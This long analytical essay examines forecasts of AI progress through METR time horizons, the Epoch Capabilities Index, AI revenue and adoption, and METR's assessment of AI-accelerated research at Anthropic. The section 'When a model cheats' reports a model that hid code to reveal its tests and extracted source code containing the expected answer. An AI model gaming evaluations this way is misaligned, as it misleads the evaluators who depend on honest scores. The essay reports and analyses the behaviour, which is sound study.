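In an exponential trend, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect a superexponential trend, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then grow from 16 hours to a work-month in 12 months rather than 13.5, and to a work-year in 21 months rather than 28. The infinite series of doublings would take 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, after which the horizon would have no limit.

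One reasonable argument is that an AI at least as good as skilled people at tasks of every length would have an unlimited horizon, because there would be no length at which it began to fall behind them. On this view, the curve has to bend upwards before AI can match people in general. Later doublings may also require fewer new skills. Someone who can run a six-month project probably needs to learn less to run a 12-month one than a beginner needs to learn to get from one-minute tasks to hour-long ones.

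The first part of this argument assumes that people succeed at long tasks, but METR's experts often didn't. In the original study, 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. If METR fitted the same curve to people, people would probably have a finite horizon too, so an AI could match them without its horizon becoming infinite. The trend might still steepen before an AI matched them.

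METR argues for an exponential trend because it fitted the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date. METR also rejected a logistic trend, which would eventually level off, because it had seen no sign of slowing.

The models released since then provide more evidence that growth has accelerated. OpenAI's o3 was already further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, estimated that the long-run rate implied a horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her own median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had accelerated. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

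The most aggressive curve has fit the 80% horizon less well. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and the reader doubted that any model would reach that level that year. None of the 2025 models in METR's series did, but Mythos Preview reached four hours a few months later, according to Naam's reading of the chart. A miss of a few months is small for a forecast of this kind, but one noisy value at the limit of what METR could measure is weak support for the curve.

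The same task lengths also fit a single increase in the growth rate. Developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2024, which may have moved the trend from one exponential to a steeper one. If the gains came from using a rapidly growing share of compute for reinforcement learning, growth could slow again once that share stops rising. The three explanations give similar task lengths up to 2026 but very different ones for 2029.

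Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that existing scales of AI ability, unlike a thermometer's, do not have units of equal size. Going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may be a bigger or smaller advance than going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks. If later doublings are smaller advances, the horizon could grow faster than exponentially without AI improving any faster. That growth would still bring forward the date when models can complete tasks that take a month of work.

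### Human time and reliability

Many critics object that the time a task takes people poorly measures its difficulty for a model. METR largely agrees, and in its March note called human time "a very imperfect proxy". Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length does matter on average, since the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in success rates in the original study. But an employer can't use length to predict whether a model will manage a particular two-hour job.

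METR replies that the trend is more reliable than any single value. A set of tasks that happens to suit language models raises every model's horizon, which moves the trend line up more than it changes the slope. This argument holds as long as the tasks suit old and new models equally. The January revision, which lowered GPT-4's horizon and raised GPT-5's, shows that they may not.

Critics including Gary Marcus object that a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable. A 50% success rate can be useful in programming, where tests catch many failures with little effort, but it would be useless in a job where mistakes are serious or hard to notice. METR answers that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate as the 50% horizon, doubling every 204 days in the original study. The 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models tested then, and about ten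 times shorter for Opus 4.6.

Many jobs require a success rate far above 80%. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives a horizon of about 20 seconds at a 99% success rate, but this measurement is not credible because a few careless failures on very easy tasks can change it enormously. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects that horizon to follow a similar trend but has not been able to test this.

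### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that tasks in real workplaces are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes the claim, made by people sharing METR's chart, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

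Kwa and colleagues tested part of this objection. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a task was novel or its environment kept changing. Models did worse on messier tasks of a given length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half of the tasks and the tidier half. In later work, METR found that models scored substantially lower when it judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

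METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, but the horizons differed widely. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

The people METR timed also knew nothing about the project beforehand. On a small set of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI results matched what the contractors' times would predict. A model with an eight-hour horizon might therefore be doing work that takes an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half.

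Using data from AI companies, Naam calculates that models complete 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Missing context could account for a factor of five to 18 of this gap, which would leave OpenAI's models between two and seven times worse on real work than METR's figures suggest.

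Naam also thinks the gap is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for two lengths of research task, and these allow a rough check:

| Human work needed | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months. At that rate, the horizon on OpenAI's research tasks would reach a work-month in about May 2029, two years later than the date in the four-month column of the earlier table. But the 80% horizon from the same fit rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, so models became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

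Two ranges are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% values lie far outside them. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, Naam is right that METR's values greatly overstate what models can do unaided in these companies. His claim that progress is also much slower holds for the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon seems to be growing nearly as fast on real tasks as on METR's tasks.

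METR tested judgement more directly in its November update. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a forecast based on coding could predict too early a date for work that depends on choosing what to do next.

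### The ceiling of the task suite

METR is least certain about the lengths of the longest tasks. By January 2026, people had completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimates for the rest. When it compared such estimates with measured times on other tasks, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The highest estimates are more likely to be too high, so these errors tend to lengthen the time horizons of the best models. One attempt to correct for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

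Replying to criticism under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author of the original study said the team had made about as few tasks as it could while keeping the margins of error acceptable. The best models have since improved so much that those tasks no longer measure them with acceptable error. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated".

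METR needs both tasks that a model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails to estimate the model's time horizon. According to Metavert, only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

Small changes to the data can greatly change the estimated horizon of a model near the ceiling of the test. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. Leaving out public tasks reduced the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a few public research tasks. David Rein, a METR researcher whom Lee quotes, insisted that people take the warnings about noise literally.

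These corrections hardly change the projected date when models will complete tasks that take a person a month of work. Lowering an estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes removes about three-quarters of a doubling, which delays that date by two to five months. The corrections matter much more to the dispute over whether progress is accelerating, because that depends heavily on the last few models. METR (2026) had already warned, in a January note on the measure's limitations, that many people overstate its precision.

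### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June, cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. It sometimes hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows when each value would reach a work-month if it doubled every four months from late June 2026.

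| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Work-month reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | October 2027 |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | November 2026 |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | METR gives none | Already reached |

Neither of the extreme values is a fair measure of ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. Counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

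METR did not consider any of the three values robust. Instead, it used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. This was a reasonable way to assess the model, but because it relied partly on the trend, the result isn't independent evidence that the trend continued.

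## Do benchmark gains show progress towards economic transformation?

Models have outgrown other benchmarks as well as METR's tasks. Epoch AI finds that the best models tend to reach near-maximum scores on benchmarks within one to three years. Forecasters who want a longer trend therefore have to combine many benchmarks, as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does. The best models' ECI scores have risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024. AI companies' revenue has grown several-fold each year, but by late 2026 AI had not had a large effect on economic growth or employment. Forecasters disagree about whether this means that change will be slow or that it has only just begun.

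### Why a single benchmark makes a poor clock

A benchmark can only distinguish between models if its tasks are neither far too hard nor far too easy for them. Otherwise, models of different ability all score near zero or all score near 100%.

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

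The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. Errors in the problems may have caused some of the early failures, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, far above the early score of 5%.

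ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve in full, may have saturated even faster. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when run with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher figure and calls the benchmark saturated.

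Someone who followed either benchmark in its first weeks would have thought models were nowhere near solving it. Forecasters also can't extrapolate scores on tests that nobody has written. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made this point in 2025 about the models of 2027, which would need harder benchmarks than any that existed then. Older tests are little help, since speech-recognition scores in 2013 gave no indication that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

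### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. It resembles one from educational testing, where statisticians compare students who took different exams. Each model has a single ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The model's expected score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

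A model's expected score is 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21, so a model needs about 13 more points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points for the same gain.

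Models can be compared even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. If a few models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second one is. This puts weak models tested only on the easy benchmark on the same scale as strong models tested only on the hard one. Ho and colleagues applied this method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used no information about release dates or training compute, so the steady rise they found over time was not built into the method.

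The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

The formula also shows how benchmark scores can jump while ability rises steadily. The table uses an invented benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope and a difficulty of 160, and assumes the best model's ability rises 14 points a year.

| Year | Best model's ability | Expected score | Gain in percentage points |
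|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 154 | 22% | 21 |
| 2 | 168 | 84% | 62 |
| 3 | 182 | 99% | 15 |

Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big an advance as one from 10% to 20%. On the invented benchmark, those rises take 3.4 and 3.9 points of ability, while a rise from 10% to 12% takes only one.

The difficulty of a new benchmark is hard to estimate while nearly every model scores close to zero. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond the best models. They suspected that they had overestimated the benchmarks' difficulty, and nine months later GPT-6 Astra had nearly completed Tier 4.

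### The trend since 2024

GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For models without this ability, the rate was 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which went back to 2021 and didn't separate the two kinds of model, estimated that the rate rose in April 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15.

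The recent rate is better established than the earlier one. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, a range wider than a year's progress at the earlier pace. The recent trend also held up in a small test. Epoch AI fitted it to models released up to June 2026, and it implied a score of about 165 for early September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, so progress was still fast but had not clearly accelerated again.

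Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and comparing how well they predicted the following months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Several other accelerating curves also did well, so the comparison is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it will be in future.

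WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration might have gone undetected. But the three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work, which make up most jobs.

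### What is a point worth?

GPT-5 scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4, and the best models now gain more than half that much each year. This comparison is not very informative, because people who have used both models have only a vague idea of how much better GPT-5 is.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a formula that converts their scores into METR's time horizons. On the ECI scale, the horizon doubles about every 4.5 points, so 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling roughly every four months. That agrees with METR's recent figures, but the agreement isn't evidence that the index tracks economic change, since METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks.

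The index has no natural unit, so the ten points from 150 to 160 may not add as much to a model's usefulness as the ten before them. A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's models do better on a leading programming benchmark than their overall ability predicts, and worse on one that uses images.

Abilities that few benchmarks test hardly affect the index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI can improve at a task through practice. The first results suggest that it struggles to do so. Most jobs require learning from experience, so an AI that couldn't do this would struggle in them even if it scored well on other benchmarks.

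Some newer benchmarks are closer to paid work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes one with questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. On a legal benchmark, a document with an invented citation gets no credit.

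On Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional assignments with several steps, the new model scored 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. The lower cost may matter more than the higher score, because employers will compare the price of AI with wages. Most of these results come from OpenAI itself. Even in a realistic test, the model is given the right files and a clear request, whereas finding the files and working out what is needed is often much of the work in an office.

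### Revenue and adoption

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. If customers pay more for AI, it is probably doing something more useful for them. Revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $100 billion a year.

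Part of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue, because its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold. Todd thinks total growth could slow again now that Anthropic has less of OpenAI's market left to take.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of benefit. Competition from free models can keep prices far below what the work is worth, and some firms are surely paying for experiments they will later abandon. And $100 billion is less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year.

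The share of firms using AI is growing much more slowly. It rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same question in the US Census Bureau's business survey, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of US firms will use AI by about 2031.

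The survey counts the firms that use AI but doesn't measure how much they use it, so it can miss a large increase in use by firms that had already adopted it. Revenue multiplied while the number of American firms using AI grew by about a fifth, so most of the extra money must have come from existing customers who spent more, from consumers or from other countries.

Neither figure is large enough to show up clearly in national statistics. According to Todd, AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If it cut the time spent on those tasks by a quarter, it saved about 1.4% of all working time. Even if everyone used that time to produce more, this would have added less than half a percentage point a year to growth over the three years after ChatGPT's release. Todd wrote in October 2026 that there had been no large effect on GDP or employment, which is roughly what one would expect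 from this estimate.

### From more code to more software

AI has improved most at programming, so any effect on finished output should appear there early. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly. In a study of 802 developers, He et al. (2026) also found that code output rose far more than the number of finished products.

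A bottleneck could produce these numbers. Suppose that writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, an increase of 180%. Everything else, such as deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with customers, takes as long as before. A release then takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or 77%, of the time it used to, so developers can make 30% more releases. The 36% is chosen to fit the result, but with that share, releases would rise by only 56% even if AI wrote the code instantly.

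Some explanations for the gap are less discouraging. Developers may be writing more software for their own use, which nobody else will download. Downloads also depend on how much time people have for new programs, which doesn't increase just because more programs exist. The MIT Sloan article appeared on 2 September 2026, so its data can't reflect the use of GPT-6 Astra or anything later. Still, treating the increase in code as an increase in software overestimates AI's effect several-fold.

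### Slow diffusion or a late surge?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations change slowly no matter what the models can do. The precedent usually cited is the slow spread of electricity through American factories.

Proponents of this view also doubt that benchmarks measure what makes work hard. Second Thoughts notes that language models had beaten people on a reading-comprehension benchmark by 2018, when they were still useless for most tasks. In METR's original study, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of the tasks involve working with a colleague or negotiating with a supplier. If such work makes up most of a job, AI could saturate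 every benchmark and people would still have to do most of that job.

Others expect the economic data to lag behind AI's abilities and to look ordinary until shortly before a sharp change. The bottleneck calculation also supports this view. If AI takes over half the work in a job, the worker can produce twice as much. At 90% it's ten times as much, and at 99% a hundred times, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks.

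Exponential growth is also easy to overlook at first. If AI revenue grew fourfold a year from its July 2026 level, it would equal about 0.3% of today's world output in mid-2027, 1% in mid-2028 and 20% in mid-2030. Either the growth would have to slow at some point or the economy would have to change enormously, and revenue so far can't show which will happen.

The disagreement is partly about whether electricity is a good precedent. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories around electric motors before they gained much, and firms may have to reorganise similarly to use today's AI well. But if AI could do an entire remote job, including the messy parts, a firm could assign it work much as it would a new employee, and a competitor could start without any old procedures to change. Adoption might then take years instead of decades, but the benchmarks don't establish that AI can do the messy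 parts.

Both views are consistent with the national statistics of 2026, and may remain so for another year or two. The output of the heaviest users would show sooner which is right, because slow adoption can't explain small gains at firms that already use AI throughout their work. If the ECI keeps rising by 14 points a year until the end of 2028, but software firms that use AI for everything they can still release only about 30% more per developer and haven't gained paying customers as a result, then the benchmarks don't measure most of what makes the work hard.

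If those firms instead produce several times as much software that people pay for, while the rest of the economy looks much as it did, the technology works and the remaining delay is in adoption. The evidence for a sharp change would be stronger still if law or consulting firms did the same, because computers can't check most of their work. So far, the studies of developers fit the slow view better, but they tested tools that are already out of date.

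## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI's help with AI research matters more for timelines than its help with ordinary software, because faster research brings better models sooner, which may speed up research again. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or near 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR called its access to the company's data unprecedented, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative.

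### From faster coding to faster progress

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up a given kind of work. That work can be a single task, such as coding an experiment, or everything a researcher does. *AI-attributable acceleration* is the factor by which AI speeds up overall AI progress. It is usually much smaller than uplift, because progress also depends on things that AI doesn't speed up.

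Suppose AI lets researchers write code five times as fast, and coding used to take half their time. Their work now takes 0.5 + 0.5/5, or 60%, of the time it took before, so they do the whole job 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as fast.

Research also needs compute for experiments, which faster coding doesn't provide. Economists often combine two equally important inputs by multiplying their square roots. If researchers become 1.67 times as productive while compute for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by a factor of √1.67, or about 1.29.

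Better methods supplied about 46% of the growth in effective compute after 2020, measured on a logarithmic scale, and larger training runs supplied the rest. If methods improve 1.29 times as fast and training runs keep growing at the same rate, overall progress speeds up by a factor of 0.46 × 1.29 + 0.54, or 1.13. The table repeats the calculation for other coding speeds.

| Uplift on coding | Uplift for the whole job | Speed of research | Speed of overall progress |
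|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 1.41 | 1.19 |

These assumptions are probably too strict. Researchers who can code faster with AI will write programs they would once have skipped, and an AI that helps them choose better experiments lets them learn more from the same chips. Still, a company could report a very large speedup in coding while its models improved only slightly faster.

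Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift for a whole job as one where a company would be equally happy to keep AI or to give it up and have its technical staff do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Anthropic had appeared to claim a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos, but Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely under this definition.

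### Trials with software developers

In early 2025, METR ran the best-known experiment on how much AI speeds up software developers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

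The trial is now out of date as a measure of how much AI helps programmers. The best models a year later could complete much longer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model that most of the developers used. The developers' mistake about their own speed is more relevant today, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

In a follow-up with newer models, reported in February 2026, METR found that developers were now 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it, depending on the group. The true speedup was probably larger, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), because some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks when they expected AI to help a lot.

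This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI makes four of them three times as fast and doesn't help with the other six, so all ten take 4/3 + 6, or about 7.3, hours, an uplift of 1.36. If the developer leaves three of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the study, the remaining seven take 6.3 hours with AI, and the measured uplift is only 1.11.

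Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. Someone supervising three agents may finish each task no sooner than before but complete three times as many. METR concluded that its method had become unreliable and started looking for others, such as using software to analyse coding agents' activity records.

### What the companies measure

The amount of code Anthropic's engineers merged per day stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude began to run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much per day as in 2024. Anthropic reported this in *When AI builds itself* and warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines, not their quality.

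Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated the overall uplift to research from producing eight times as much code. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every standard economic model he tried gave a more than twofold uplift. He stressed that this was his own opinion and that others at METR disagreed.

The square-root formula shows roughly how such an argument works. If coding and all other work matter equally, eight times as much code gives an uplift of √8, or about 2.8. If eight new lines are only as useful as four old ones, the uplift falls to 2. If new lines are as useful as old ones but coding has a weight of one quarter instead of one half, the uplift is about 1.7.

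A commenter on Kwa's note considered a stricter case, in which every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If the other work used to take half of everyone's time, people could at most double their code output before the other work filled all their time. Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output therefore rules out such a strict bottleneck, unless much of the new code is padding or waste.

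In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its research and development that AI automates. It found that the share of work Claude "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This share does not measure speed. If the 26% took no human time and everything else took as long as before, Anthropic's staff would be only 1.35 times as productive (1/0.74). Any larger uplift would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

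OpenAI said in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security reported that over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks rose quickly between March and October, but they don't show how much sooner its next model will arrive.

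### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, using the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

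Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

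The unreleased models made a large difference to what METR could conclude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. METR could place them on the same timeline as public models by using the date when most employees gained access. The public models alone left open the possibility that Mythos was a single large jump, after which progress continued at its old pace. The newer models made a lasting increase in the pace look more likely, which matters for extrapolating the trend.

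METR's overall judgement also drew on interviews and on evidence it could not publish. Most staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had expected a smaller speedup because research gets harder as a field advances and progress depends heavily on compute. A large speedup would therefore probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

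The obvious alternative explanation was faster growth in training compute. The earlier rate of improvement already reflected steady compute growth, so compute could explain the faster rise in scores only if it had grown faster than before. METR had Anthropic's figures for training compute and was confident that faster compute growth did not explain the acceleration.

That still left several possible causes of the acceleration. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR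 described this figure as a guess, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure either.

If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the acceleration due to AI is a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.8. With the same share, the factor is about 1.2 if progress is 1.3 times as fast and 2.6 if it is three times as fast. These figures are relative to a period when researchers already had some help from AI, so they would be slightly higher relative to no AI at all.

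AI contributed mostly by assisting people rather than working alone, although METR saw signs that independent work by AI would soon matter more.

### What the staff said

Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much more productive AI made them. In October, their average answer for the most capable internal model was about 12 times. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Mythos 5.

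METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little effort, and how much AI helps one person isn't the same as how much it speeds up the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

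In a survey it described in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The answers can differ a lot, so a question about only one of them can mislead. For example, someone who uses AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of a day has made it much faster, but may never have thought the chart worth a day's work.

Even so, a 12-fold uplift is compatible with a twofold overall acceleration. In the earlier calculation, 12 times as much labour speeds up research by a factor of √12, or about 3.5, and overall progress by a factor of about 2.1. METR likewise found the surveys and interviews consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

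Under the same formula, an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.8 requires an uplift of about 7.5 for the whole job, but the code figures from spring suggested an uplift between two and three. That range fits the bottom of METR's estimate much better. The true acceleration is probably well below two, unless staff have become far more productive since the spring or a shortage of compute holds research back less than the formula assumes.

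### Why the figure is so uncertain

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choices METR made in its analysis. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would put Anthropic's at a disadvantage in the comparison.

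A slow comparison period would also make the speedup look larger than it is. Suppose Anthropic gained 10 points a year before October 2025, when 13 would have been normal for a company in its position, and has gained 19 a year since. Its progress would be 1.9 times as fast as before but less than 1.5 times the normal rate. METR thought Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

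The index also consists of tasks whose answers a computer or another model can grade. Scores on such tasks could rise quickly while the models' judgement about which experiments to run improves more slowly. But METR noted that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and that some growth rates had recently risen again.

Outsiders can't check how METR weighed all this. Its full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information, but it said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

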